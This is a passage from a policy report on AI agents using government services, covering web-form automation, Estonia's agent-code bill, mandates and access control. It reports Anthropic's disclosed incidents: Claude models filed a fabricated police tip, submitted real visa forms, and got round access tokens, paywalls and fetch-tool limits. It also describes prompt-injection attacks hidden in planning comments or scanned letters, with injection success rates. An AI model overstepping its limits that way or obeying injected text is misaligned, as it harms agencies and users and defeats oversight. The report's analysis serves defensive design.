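Albania has not documented whether Diella has any access to its tender systems, but many agents don't need a government to give them access. An agent that can read a page, fill in a form and press "submit" can use any public service with a website, whether or not the agency has built an API. This is the most serious objection to the claim that existing infrastructure determines where agents can act.

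If the objection is right, registries and data exchanges matter much less than the quality of AI models. Each better model would extend what agents can do in every country with online forms, without any government decision. For a parent's agent, a country with a decent website and databases from the 1990s might be almost as open as Estonia. Even in Estonia, the agent would probably have to use the website, since X-Road has no obvious place for it.

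### How an agent operates a website

Suppose that a parent logs in to a benefits portal and asks an agent to complete the claim. The agent repeats a short cycle:

1. The browser passes the current page to the AI model, along with the parent's instructions and a record of what the agent has done so far.
2. The model chooses one action, such as typing the child's date of birth into a box.
3. A control program carries out the action in the browser.
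4. The page changes, and the browser passes the new version to the model.
5. The cycle continues until the model judges that it has finished, or that it needs the parent's help.

As in Jordan and colleagues' test, some agents work from a page's code and others from screenshots. Code is more precise, but an agent that relies on it can get stuck if a form's boxes have no labels. Screenshots work on almost any page, though a pop-up can cover the button the agent needs. Many agents use both. Blind people's screen readers already rely on largely the same labels that help agents, so an agency that makes its forms accessible also makes them easier for agents to operate.

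Agents have become much better at using websites. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. The best agent completed 14% of the tasks, compared with 78% for people. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that its browser agent had completed 58%. In March 2026 it reported that GPT-5.4 had completed 75% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a broader test of operating a computer, on which people complete about 72%. Stronger models have come out since, so agents could do more by late 2026 than these scores show.

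A test score is still weak evidence of how well an agent will handle a particular government form. Test sites don't usually require a national identity login or a code from the user's phone, and a failed attempt harms nobody. An agent is also more likely to make a mistake on a long form. If it fills in each of 40 boxes correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole form right only about 67% of the time (0.99 to the power of 40). At 99.9% per box, it gets the whole form right about 96% of the time. A good agent will reread the form and correct some of its mistakes, and the website may reject an impossible date, but it will accept a date that is plausible and wrong.

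### What an agency cannot tell or control

When an agent uses a website made for people, the agency loses information and control that a well-designed interface for software would provide.

| | Public form | Parent's own login | Interface designed for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency knows about the sender | Somebody sent the form | The parent logged in | Which agent sent the request, and for whom |
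| What the agent can do | Whatever the form allows | Everything the parent can do in the account | Only what the parent and the agency have permitted |
| What the log contains | A time and an internet address | The parent's session | The agent's actions, separate from the parent's |
| How to stop the agent | Block the address or close the form | Lock the parent's account | Withdraw that agent's access |

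An agent could identify itself voluntarily, but a website made for people usually has no reliable way to verify its identity. The lack of limits on what the agent can do is probably more dangerous. A parent may want the agent only to finish a claim, but the same login may also let it change the bank account that receives the money. The parent can tell the agent not to change the account details, but the website cannot enforce that instruction because it has no setting that restricts a session to submitting a claim.

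If the bank account changes, the log will show that the parent changed it. The parent may blame the agent, and the agency has no record that would show which of them did it. A fraudster who stole the password could leave the same entries.

Text on a web page can also mislead an agent. Someone who comments on a planning application could include text telling any agent that reads the page to send its user's details elsewhere. People would ignore the comment, but an agent might mistake it for an instruction. An API that returns only the application number and its status would give an attacker much less opportunity to do this.

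### The incidents Anthropic reported in October 2026

Schmitz and colleagues found almost no agents submitting anything to governments on their own, but some had already done so. On 9 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes what its Claude models had done on real servers and websites, including websites belonging to US federal, state and local agencies.

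In the best-documented case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings, and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it might have information and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

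Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. A person would probably understand that inventing evidence in a murder case was unacceptable, even without a rule against it. The model either did not infer this or did not act on it.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Counting from 18 July, the police found out after 81 days. The White House was told that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, which suggests that detection took most of that time. The police were unlikely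 to find the source themselves because nothing identified the tip as coming from an AI model.

Anthropic's models also sent visa applications to the State Department. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a department official who said that a model under test had submitted one non-immigrant visa application in May and 19 in August through the public form on the department's website. The department had processed none of them, and the model had not broken into any department systems. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load. If so, the agents were meant to practise on a copy of the service and used the real one when the copy was unavailable.

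The other incidents involved getting around technical limits:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, identifies it as a university's.
- It reached data that an access token or a fee was supposed to protect. In one case it queried a state agency's database without paying. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) also mentions attempts to use property-map tools without authorisation or payment.
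- It used services that shorten web addresses to escape the limits of its own tool for fetching pages. The operator of one such service, da.gd, contacted Anthropic.

Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The murder tip looks different, since nothing had blocked the model. It had a vague task and a form that accepted anything. An agency therefore has to prepare for agents that evade its controls and also for those that use a form in a way nobody intended.

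Anthropic found most of the cases in a review, begun in July, of transcripts recording what the models did. The reviewers started with cybersecurity tests in which internet access was supposed to be off, then extended the search to runs where Claude could have reached the internet, and finally to less serious behaviour. The review continues, and Anthropic plans to report new cases. As Rijo notes, it has not disclosed how many incidents it found or transcripts it checked, so outsiders cannot work out how often agents behave like this.

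Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It notified the agencies involved, began changing how it trains its models, and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked. According to the company, the new tools blocked every case it had described. That is a reasonable first test, but blocking behaviour that nobody has seen yet is harder. The measures apply to Anthropic's own testing and don't protect a police website from agents run by other companies or members of the public.

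The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded by telling all AI companies that they must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, which it called "not optional". But companies can only disclose incidents they have detected, and Curi and colleagues note that the task force did not explain how it would enforce the demand or what penalties would apply.

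These incidents support the objection in one important respect. Agents made submissions to the police department and the State Department, though neither had built an interface for agents. But none of the 21 known submissions led to an official action. The tip went to a spam folder, and most people who apply for a US visa must also pay a fee and attend an interview. The agents could start these procedures through a website, but other systems and people controlled what happened next.

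### Block, tolerate or offer an interface

When AI agents use a government agency's website, the agency can try to block them, tolerate them or give them an official means of access. It can choose differently for each form.

Blocking agents makes sense where a false submission could do serious harm and few people need help from software. An agency can set puzzles that are hard for programs, limit how many forms one address may send, or look for typing that is too fast and regular to be human. These measures deter crude programs and help contain sudden floods of requests. They work less well against an agent that runs in the user's own browser, because its traffic looks much like the user's. They can also shut out disabled people who rely on assistive software. An agent that helps someone with poor eyesight fill in a form may be hard to distinguish from one that sends spam.

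Philadelphia could require everyone who uses its online police tip line to log in with a verified identity. That would have stopped Claude, but it would also stop witnesses who are afraid to give their names, and those witnesses are a large part of the reason the site exists. Better filtering is a more sensible response, especially since the existing filter caught Claude's tip.

Tolerating agents costs the agency nothing at first and helps people immediately. A parent who struggles with official language can submit a claim without waiting years for the agency to build an API. The agency can reduce the risks with fairly small changes, such as checking submissions for duplicates or messaging the parent outside the browser before a new bank account takes effect. It could also publish a practice copy of each important form and keep it running. If Cross is right about the visa applications, a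 reliable practice copy might have prevented them.

The disadvantages grow with the number of agents. Officials have to read every submission, and German social courts are already struggling with claims that language models drafted but people still submitted. If agents also submit the claims, they remove the remaining effort that limits how many claims people file. A redesigned page can also break thousands of agents at once.

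With a governed interface, the agency decides which agents may connect, what each may do and how to cut one off. This makes most sense for actions that are frequent, have clear rules and affect somebody's money or legal position, such as tax filing. The agency has to pay for the interface, keep it working and settle how an agent proves whom it represents. A small office with 50 applications a year would probably do better to spend the money on phone support.

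An API will not control agents if the website remains an easier way to do the same thing. An agent whose API request is refused may open a browser and try the form, much as Claude found other routes to restricted data. An agency that limits bank account changes through its API must therefore apply equally strong checks on its website, or the limits will restrict only the agents that don't try to get around them.

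### Starting with public data: Boston and the Government Publishing Office

The first government interfaces for agents mostly avoid these problems by offering information that is already public. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an agency runs a server that lists the tools agents can use, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The agent's model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server runs the request and returns the result. The agent doesn't have to interpret a page's layout or guess which button to press.

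Boston's MCP work began with datasets the city already published, such as building permits and residents' requests for repairs. A resident could ask an agent how many potholes people had reported on a street and get an answer from the city's records instead of from the AI model's training. To let agents report new potholes, the city would need a server that can create requests, a way to reject duplicates and someone to deal with reports of potholes that don't exist.

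The Government Publishing Office made the same choice with its read-only server. Every caller gets the same documents, so the office does not need to know whom an agent represents or what that person has authorised. The worst likely outcome is that the agent misreads a regulation, which it could also do on the website.

Starting with open data is sensible because staff can learn how agents behave before anything important depends on them. But success with open data is weak evidence that an agency is ready for level 4 of the access ladder, where software submits requests with legal effect, because an open data server does not test how the agency handles identity, authority and correction.

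Both projects also depended on earlier work. Boston and the Publishing Office had already put their data online in forms that software could query, and MCP made existing APIs easier for AI models to use. An agency whose records are in an isolated database could install an MCP server quickly, but the server would have nothing to connect to.

### Old systems in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom is a good place to examine the objection, because it has well-designed government websites in front of many old systems. The government's *State of Digital Government Review*, published in January 2025, estimated that 28% of central government systems were legacy technology in 2024, up from 26% the year before. A system counts as legacy if its supplier no longer supports it, staff cannot update it, or it is too expensive or risky to keep. The share varied widely elsewhere, reaching 60% in some health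 service trusts and 70% in some police forces. In March 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that 21 of the 72 highest-risk legacy systems still had no funding for repairs.

These figures are better evidence of how hard it would be to open government systems to software than of how many are closed to it now. An unsupported database may have a good API, and a new case management system may have none. Legacy systems also differ in importance, since one old payment system can affect more services than a hundred old staff directories.

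GOV.UK, the government's main website, could be easier for agents to use than the systems behind it. Its design guidance recommends clear labels and, in most cases, one question per page, which helps software as well as people. An agent could fill in a British form quite reliably even if an official later retypes the answers into a much older database. Where there is no online form, the agent can only draft letters. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency alone was handling about 45,000 letters a day when the review came out.

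Faster submission can lengthen waits if the office behind the website cannot keep up. Suppose an office processes 1,000 applications a week, and agents raise the number it receives each week from 1,000 to 1,200. After ten weeks it has a backlog of 2,000, and a new applicant waits two weeks longer for a decision than before, even though the agents have completed their part of every application.

The government is also building its own assistants. On 27 January 2026 it announced it had chosen Anthropic to build and pilot a GOV.UK assistant, which AI News (2026) describes as agentic. It will serve jobseekers first. Anthropic says its engineers will work with civil servants at the Government Digital Service so that the government can eventually maintain the system itself.

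The service has been testing GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from official guidance. According to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (March 2026), the latest version runs on Claude models and coped comfortably with demand. It is designed not to answer questions outside the guidance. In the website pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question, and the team was working on a fix.

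An assistant that explains guidance doesn't need access to anyone's records, so old databases don't hinder it. The jobseekers' assistant could also give advice and direct people to services without that access. To submit a benefit claim, it would need either an API from the Department for Work and Pensions or permission to use the department's web form. Permission to use the form would probably be quicker to arrange, but the department could not then tell the government's own agent from the claimant.

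## Establishing whom an agent acts for

A department can tell an agent from a claimant only if its identity system records each separately. Designers of these systems distinguish identifiers, credentials and mandates. An identifier shows which person or company a record is about. A credential lets somebody prove who they are or some other fact about themselves. A mandate sets out what one party may do for another.

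Every resident of Estonia has an isikukood, an 11-digit personal code. Registries, banks, pharmacies and school portals file their records under it. When the benefit agency asks the population register about a child, the code ensures that both are dealing with the same child. The code is not secret, since it appears on invoices and class lists. Ilves notes that it locates a person's records but does not protect them.

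To log in, an Estonian also needs a credential, such as an ID card or the phone-based Mobile-ID or Smart-ID, each protected by PINs. Ilves counts nearly 500 million such logins a year, or about one a day for each resident.

Accepting an identifier as a credential makes impersonation easier. American companies have often treated knowledge of a Social Security number as evidence of identity, which lets a thief with a leaked number open accounts in somebody else's name. Agents would make this practice more dangerous, because an agent that sorts its user's documents will often come across such numbers.

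### Lending an agent a login

A parent who lends an agent their own login removes all three distinctions. The agent uses the parent's identifier and credential, and it needs no mandate because the login already gives it all the parent's powers.

The risk is greater in Estonia than in a country where a login opens only one website. An Estonian ID card has one PIN for logging in and another for signing, and a digital signature has the same legal force as a handwritten one. An agent with access to the card and both PINs could sign a loan agreement or vote online. To shut the agent out, the parent would have to change the PINs or suspend the card's certificates, and suspending them would lock the parent out too.

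### How an accountant files for a company

Estonians already have a better way to let other people act for them. Suppose that a small company hires an accountant to file its tax returns:

1. A board member logs in to the Tax and Customs Board's portal and enters the accountant's personal code.
2. The board member chooses what she may do, such as view the company's tax account or submit its returns.
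3. The accountant logs in with her own ID card and chooses to act for the company.
4. She files the return, and the tax office can see that she filed it and for which company.
5. When she leaves, the company removes her permissions. She keeps her login, which she still needs for her own taxes and for other clients.

The tax office can therefore tell that the accountant is not the owner, what the owner has allowed her to do and when her authority ends. Ilves describes similar mandates for parents, who can see their children's prescriptions, and for companies, which can let one employee view the bank account and another prepare payments while only a board member approves the large ones. Each mandate links the identifier of whoever gives the authority to the identifier of whoever receives it.

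Estonia also has a shared service for mandates, Pääsuke. According to RIA, it is used to manage and verify representation and access rights in connected services. A business can manage its representatives there instead of on every agency's website separately. A service that has not connected still needs its own list of representatives, so a company that dismisses its accountant may have to remove her in several places.

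These permissions can be very detailed. Ilves found more than 191 that he could grant for tax and customs reporting alone. This detail would help limit what an agent can do, but few people will read 191 options before delegating a tax return. Many would probably grant far too much, or copy whatever the agent's developer recommends. Agencies could offer a few ready-made bundles, such as "prepare my annual return but do not submit it", and keep the full list for people who need it.

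Bookkeeping software can already do much of an accountant's work, including drafting the tax return. But it has no identifier, so a mandate can't name it as the business owner's representative. When it files through the owner's login, the tax office sees only the owner. Estonia's proposal is meant to give such software an identifier.

### The agent code, from June to November 2026

Estonia's proposal for "AI ID codes" became public on 17 June 2026, when Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed the plan from his AI advisory board. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) says that agents would act for people, companies or organisations within limits that others could verify and audit. A user might limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a fixed amount. People would no longer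 have to give an agent access to all their rights, services and data.

Some of the press took this to mean that Estonia would give machines legal rights. Bloomberg said so in its headline, and a former minister wrote about the world's first official non-human member of society. Ilves replied in August that the plan included no new rights or legal personhood for agents. He was giving his own view of public discussions, not government policy, but his account has more technical detail than the June announcement.

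In the design he describes, a person requests a "linked machine identity", a second code in the same format as the personal code but from a separate series, probably starting with 9. A separate register links this code to its owner. The first digit of a personal code shows the holder's sex and century of birth, so nobody alive has a code that starts with 9. Databases that store 11-digit codes could hold the new one without a redesign, but programs that calculate a person's age from the code would need an update.

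The second code would belong to the person rather than to a particular agent. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka, a former government chief information officer, who notes that someone might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a day. Registering each one would be tedious, and the records would soon be out of date. With one code for all of them, a user could switch to a new agent without redoing every mandate. But an agency would know only that one of the parent's agents had changed an address, not which one, unless the agent also identified itself another way.

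Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), summarising a report by the public broadcaster ERR, says the original plan let individuals and companies register agents, and allowed several per person. By October, a narrower draft let only individuals register at first, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further.

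This is a cautious start, but it leaves out the companies whose routine filings are among the best uses for an agent. It also leaves unclear whether the accountant, if she registers an agent, can let it use the permissions her client gave her. The client chose a person it trusted, and may not want her software to file its returns. A mandate should therefore specify whether the recipient can pass it on.

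The government allowed 12 days for comments on the draft, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in the Russian-language Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости. By 19 October, practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had criticised the draft, while other ministries had said nothing. Daily Baltic reports that none of those ministries approved it by the deadline and that the State Chancellery was the only government body that did. Some ministries may have had doubts, but 12 days is also very little time to study a new kind of identity.

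The cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November, just under five months after the announcement. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* that the bill would amend the Public Information Act to let people register a unique agent code. The Act also governs the state's databases, so it is a natural place to create a new register. A separate bill to amend the same Act concerns a tool that shows people which agencies have looked at their data (Daily Baltic, *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases*, 2026).

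The agent bill must pass three readings in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, to become law. The next election is due on 7 March 2027, and unfinished bills lapse when a parliament's term ends. If the agent bill lapses, the next government will have to decide whether to start again.

The episode is mixed evidence for the claim that infrastructure determines where agents can act. Estonia could write a bill within months largely because it already had a common identifier and years of experience with digital mandates. But it had both for years while software still had no recognised way to act for anyone, and the change now depends on a vote. Leaving out companies was also the government's choice, since the tax portal already handles their mandates.

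### What a register entry can prove

The most detailed public criticism came from Cybernetica, the company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, and warned that adopting it in that form could be dangerous. It advised ministries not to approve the draft.

Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, told ERR that registering an agent does not make it secure. He said an agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, both about as secure as an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. The draft would give agents an identifier but no such credential. Ansper said that agents with weaker protection but broad authority from their users could lower overall security.

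Delegating to an agent could weaken security. Suppose an owner can file company tax returns only with an ID card and a PIN, then gives the same authority to an agent that logs in with a password saved on a laptop. A thief who copies the password can file false returns without the card or PIN, even though the portal still requires both from the owner.

Cybernetica developed technology that Smart-ID uses, so it has a commercial interest in strong authentication. The objection is still sound, because if an agent's code is no more secret than a personal code, anyone who has seen it can type it into a request.

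An entry in the register can prove who registered a code and when. It cannot by itself prove that the software presenting the code belongs to that person, which a credential would prove, or that the person approved the request, which a mandate would prove.

Even with both, an agency could not assume that a request without an agent code came from a human. Some people will keep lending agents their own logins because it is easier, and fraudsters have no reason to label their software. The code still makes the records more accurate by identifying honest users' agents. An agency that applies stricter checks to labelled agents also has to avoid making the checks so strict that users prefer to hide their agents.

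Economy minister Liina Vahtras, who is responsible for the proposal, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, not give AI agents identities of their own. Her reply addresses the fear that Estonia is creating legal persons. It doesn't resolve Ansper's concern, because a code that distinguishes a parent from the parent's agent is reliable only if other people's software can't use it.

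Her case for regulating agents at all is stronger. She pointed out that people already let agents analyse their emails, review their bank balances and buy plane tickets, sometimes with their credit card details. Without regulation, these people would continue to lend agents their logins, which is worse than using a well-designed official code. But lending a login is not obviously worse than using a badly protected code, because people may trust an official code with authority they would never give to an ordinary app.

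According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the code in the bill the cabinet approved should not only label agents but also ensure that their actions are secure, controllable and linked to a specific person. Supporters called the plan a bold step, while critics called it a PR stunt. Which of them is right depends on what else an agent must present with its code, who issues it, and whether agencies must check it before they accept a request. A register cannot supply these details. RIA's Reason Reserve project, which runs until April 2028, is working on the agencies' side of this problem.

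### Tokens, wallets and company certificates

A state could let agents act for people without an agent code by using access tokens, digital wallets or company certificates. These differ in what the agency learns from them and in how easily somebody can withdraw the agent's authority.

| Method | What the receiving agency learns | How the authority ends |
|---|---|---|
| Agent code with a mandate | Whose agent is calling and, if the agency checks the mandate, what it may do | The person cancels the mandate, with effect from the agency's next check |
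| OAuth access token | Which app is calling, for which user and with what scope | The user or agency cancels the permission, though a token already issued may work until it expires |
| Wallet credential | The facts that the credential discloses, and who vouches for them | The issuer revokes it, or it expires |
| Company certificate | Which company runs the software | The issuer revokes the certificate for all the company's customers, or the company stops serving one of them |

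OAuth is an open standard that lets an app use part of someone's account without getting their password. Many people have used it to connect a calendar to another app, and MCP servers that require a login generally use it too. For a benefit claim, the agent sends the parent to the agency's login page with a list of the permissions it is requesting. The parent logs in there with their own credential and approves the list. The agency's authorisation server then gives the agent an access token, a piece of data it attaches to each request. The token might let the agent read the family's record and submit a claim but not change the bank account.

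An ordinary token does not always show that an agent is acting. Token exchange, a 2020 extension to OAuth, distinguishes impersonation, in which the software looks like the user, from delegation, in which the token identifies both the user and the software. An agency that wants to tell the two apart has to ask for delegation tokens. India's UPI Circle makes a similar distinction for payments by marking the sender as a delegate.

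Cancelling an agent's permission may not stop it immediately. When the parent cancels, the authorisation server stops issuing new tokens, but many systems check a token's signature and expiry time without checking with the server that it is still valid. If tokens last an hour, the agent could keep acting for up to an hour after the parent cancels. Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay, and an agency could check with the server before any important change. Ansper's warning applies here too, because anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it. Developers can prevent this by tying each token to a secret key that the agent must also prove it holds.

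An agency could introduce OAuth for one service without a register of agents or a national identifier like Estonia's isikukood, and probably without a new law. A country that lacks such an identifier could therefore still open some services to citizens' agents, which counts against the strong claim about inherited systems. Tasks that involve several agencies are harder. If a family's case needs five of them, the parent may have to approve the agent five times, and the permission to "read family data" may mean something different at each agency. Common identifiers and a shared mandate service could reduce the five approvals to one.

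The European Union is taking another approach to identity by requiring member states to offer their residents a European Digital Identity Wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone app that stores signed credentials, such as proof of age or a driving licence, and lets the holder show only the necessary part. For example, a shop can learn that a customer is over 18 without seeing their date of birth.

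A wallet credential could also carry a mandate. The state or the parent would sign a statement that a specific agent may submit a specific claim. The agent would present the statement and prove that it holds the matching secret key. The agency could check the signature without reporting each use to a central register, which protects the parent's privacy. Using a single agent code everywhere weakens that privacy, because agencies could compare their records and work out everything a person's agents do.

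An agent carries a copy of its credential, and cancelling the credential does not remove that copy. The issuer can publish a list of revoked credentials, which every agency must then check, or it can issue credentials that last a day or less and cancel one by not replacing it. EU law also requires that the holder of a digital identity wallet have sole control over sharing its contents, so a parent, for example, shouldn't simply hand their wallet to an agent. The agent needs its own credential, and member states would have to agree on what that should contain.

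Company certificates, which X-Road uses to identify its members, are the oldest method. They work well when a company files its own tax returns or an agency runs its own agent, but badly when a company serves a million parents, as in Arvenia, because the certificate names only the company. The agency has to rely on the company to say which parent made a request, and may never learn that a parent has withdrawn permission. If the company behaves badly, revoking its certificate cuts off all one million parents.

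MolTrust, a vendor in this market, points out that a certificate does not by itself show what its holder may do, such as spend up to €500. Estonia already keeps such limits separate from its certificates. An accountant's ID card contains nothing about her clients, and the tax office looks up her permissions elsewhere. MolTrust nevertheless presents Estonia with a choice between extending its certificates to include limits and putting them in a separate layer, and notes that the EU is already moving towards the second option with its digital identity wallet.

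The methods can therefore work together. A parent's agent could have an agent code as its identifier, a secret key with a certificate as its credential, and a mandate sent to the agency in an OAuth token or a wallet. Anyone assessing such a system should ask which part does each job, because a well-designed part can distract from a missing one.

### A mandate that expires halfway through

Suppose that Anna lives in Belmora, the imaginary state whose hospitals register births on paper. She wants an agent to claim child benefit for her new son, and signs this mandate:

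| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Person represented | Anna, by her personal code |
| Representative | Anna's agent code, with the public half of the agent's secret key |
| Service | Child benefit, at the benefit agency |
| Permitted actions | Read the family's address; prepare and submit a claim; read and answer the agency's questions about it |
| Excluded actions | Change the bank account; withdraw the claim |
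| Limit | One claim, for one child |
| Valid | From 1 March until the end of 14 March |
| Passing it on | Not allowed |
| Withdrawal | By Anna at any time, in the mandate register |
| Signature | Anna's, dated 1 March |

The public key lets the agency check that a request comes from the agent Anna chose. Without it, the mandate would have the weakness Ansper identified.

On 3 March the agent retrieves the family's address, finds no electronic birth record and asks Anna for the certificate. She collects it from the hospital on 12 March. The agent submits the claim that afternoon, and the agency checks the mandate and issues a receipt. On 16 March an official who cannot read the hospital's stamp asks for a better copy by 30 March. When the agent tries to open the message the next day, the agency's system blocks access because the mandate expired at midnight on 14 March.

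The claim should remain valid because the agent had authority when it submitted it, just as a company's tax return remains valid after the accountant who filed it leaves. But the agent can no longer read or answer the official's question. If the agency sends the question only to the agent, Anna may not find out about it until her claim has failed. The agency should therefore send important messages to her as well. When it refuses the agent access, it should also tell the agent that the mandate has expired, so that the agent can ask her for a new one. The agent must not be able to renew the mandate itself.

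If the hospital had taken until 15 March to produce the certificate, the agent would have had a finished draft but no right to submit it. The system should then keep the draft so that Anna can submit it herself or sign a new mandate. It should also check, by the agency's own clock, that the mandate is valid when the claim arrives. If it checked only at login, an agent that logged in at 23:50 on the mandate's last day could still submit the claim after midnight.

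Some tasks need two changes to be made together. If Anna had also asked the agent to update her address at both the population register and the benefit agency, the mandate could expire between the two changes, leaving the family with different addresses in two official databases. One solution is to check the mandate once, just before the first change, and treat both changes as a single action. This extends the agent's authority, perhaps by a few seconds, but avoids leaving Anna's records in conflict.

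A longer mandate would also have prevented the problem with the official's question, but it would have given a faulty or stolen agent more time to do damage. Giving the permissions different end dates would be safer. The right to submit could end as soon as the agency receives one claim, while the right to read and answer questions about it could last until the agency decides.

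## Setting what an agent may do and when a person must approve

Anna's mandate allowed her agent to submit a claim but not to change her bank account. A mandate can include only permissions that the benefit agency offers and enforces, so the agency has to decide which permissions to offer and which steps need a person's approval.

Estonia's RIA began its Reason Reserve project in May 2026. It plans to test agents in one complete service process to find out where a person should intervene, approve or sign. The €1 million budget is small for two years' work and will probably pay for common requirements and a pilot, but not for changes to many services.

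### Reading, acting and approving

RIA wants agencies to treat permission separately for retrieving information, performing actions, and obtaining a person's approval or signature.

Permission to read and permission to submit should be granted separately. A parent may want an agent to read the family's benefit record to find out why a payment is late, but not to withdraw the claim. Permission to submit shouldn't include permission to read either, because reading is sometimes riskier. If an agent submits a wrong address, an official can correct it, but nobody can undo the leak of a medical record.

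The value of an approval depends on who gives it. A parent who signs a claim declares that its contents are true and may be held responsible if they are not. An agent can copy every fact correctly from the registers, but the registers may not show that the parents separated last week. If the agent could also approve its own draft, the approval would add nothing. Relatedly, EU law requires advanced electronic signatures to rely on data that the signer can keep under their sole control.

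### Where to put the limits

Suppose the agent must not change the bank account. The parent or the developer can write this limit into the AI model's instructions. The developer can build it into the agent's software, which blocks the change whatever the model outputs. Or the agency can build it into the receiving system, which rejects the request. According to ComplexDiscovery, an Estonian working group's Kratt Nation paper argues that the limits belong in the receiving system.

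The best reason to agree is that an agency controls little beyond its own system. Parents will bring agents from many companies, and the agency can't inspect each one's instructions or software, but it can check every request. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) makes a similar point about ordinary client-server software, in which a server decides whether to carry out another program's request. Desai and Riedl argue that this design can constrain AI agents in ways arguably stronger than the law's methods of disciplining human agents. A server can refuse a request before anything happens, whereas a company sues an accountant after she has exceeded her authority.

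*Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital (Loosemore, 2026), describes three checks that a service makes on every request with serious consequences. The service first verifies the digital signature of whoever runs the agent. It then checks that the person's permission covers this exact action and is still valid. Finally, it applies its own rules, such as a spending cap or a requirement that the person confirm again. If the request passes, the service carries it out and sends the person a receipt; otherwise it refuses and gives a reason. The third check is especially useful because it also works on an agent that uses the website through a parent's login and presents no signature or permission.

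An agency needs such limits partly because of "prompt injection" (Krebs on Security, 2026), the kind of attack attempted in the planning comment that contained instructions for agents. A scanned letter in a benefit file could likewise contain a line in tiny print telling any AI model that reads it to change the claimant's bank details. The model has no completely reliable way to tell such a line from its genuine instructions.

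How often these attacks succeed depends on what the agent is doing. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, no attack worked in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. With 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models may resist better, but an agency that accepts documents from the public gives attackers many chances. If each malicious letter had an independent 0.1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 1,000 letters would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000).

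Attacks also appear to be getting more common. One type, indirect prompt injection, hides instructions in material an agent reads. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point's detections of these attacks rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. These figures don't show how many of the attacks worked.

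| What goes wrong | Limit in the model's instructions | Limit in the agent's software | Limit in the receiving system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misunderstands the parent and tries to change the bank account | Usually stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| A letter contains a hidden instruction to change the account | Often stops it, but the letter may win | Stops it, unless the attacker can alter the software | Stops it |
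| The developer releases a faulty update | May stop it | May fail along with the update | Stops it |
| The agent enters a wrong date of birth in a permitted claim | May prompt the model to check | Helps only if the software checks the date | Helps only if the agency compares it with a register |
| The agent tries the agency's website instead of its API | May stop it | Stops it if the software also controls the browser | Stops it only if the website has the same limit |

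Software limits are stronger than instructions, but outsiders have trouble checking them. *Grimlock*, a security design published by the games company Roblox, notes that such limits become hard to enforce consistently and to audit, so it moves them out of the agent's code into a separate guard that issues short-lived access tokens. A second guard at the receiving end then checks the sender's identity and permissions again.

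The receiving system is poorly suited to enforcing some limits, though. Anna might want her agent to claim child benefit only if this would not reduce another payment, or to avoid contacting her former partner. The agency doesn't know about these wishes and probably shouldn't. It also can't stop an agent from sending her documents to an unrelated website. The Kratt Nation argument is therefore strongest for changes to official records. For these other limits, Anna still needs protections in the agent's own software.

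### Building narrow permissions

A good scope describes an action that a parent would recognise, such as "submit one child benefit claim for this child". An agency might prefer to offer "manage benefits" because it is easier to build, but a parent who grants it may not realise that it also lets the agent withdraw a claim. The agent's access should also end soon after the task does.

Many older systems give each connected program a single account with full permissions. An agency can instead build one service that returns records and another that changes them, each with its own credentials. It can then split its agent into two programs. One reads scanned letters and returns a few fixed fields, such as the child's name and date of birth. The other updates the claim from those fields and never receives the letter. A hidden instruction could still make the first program return a wrong date, but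 it could not make the second change a bank account. If the old database cannot enforce the split, an adapter in front of it can, provided the agency blocks any route around the adapter.

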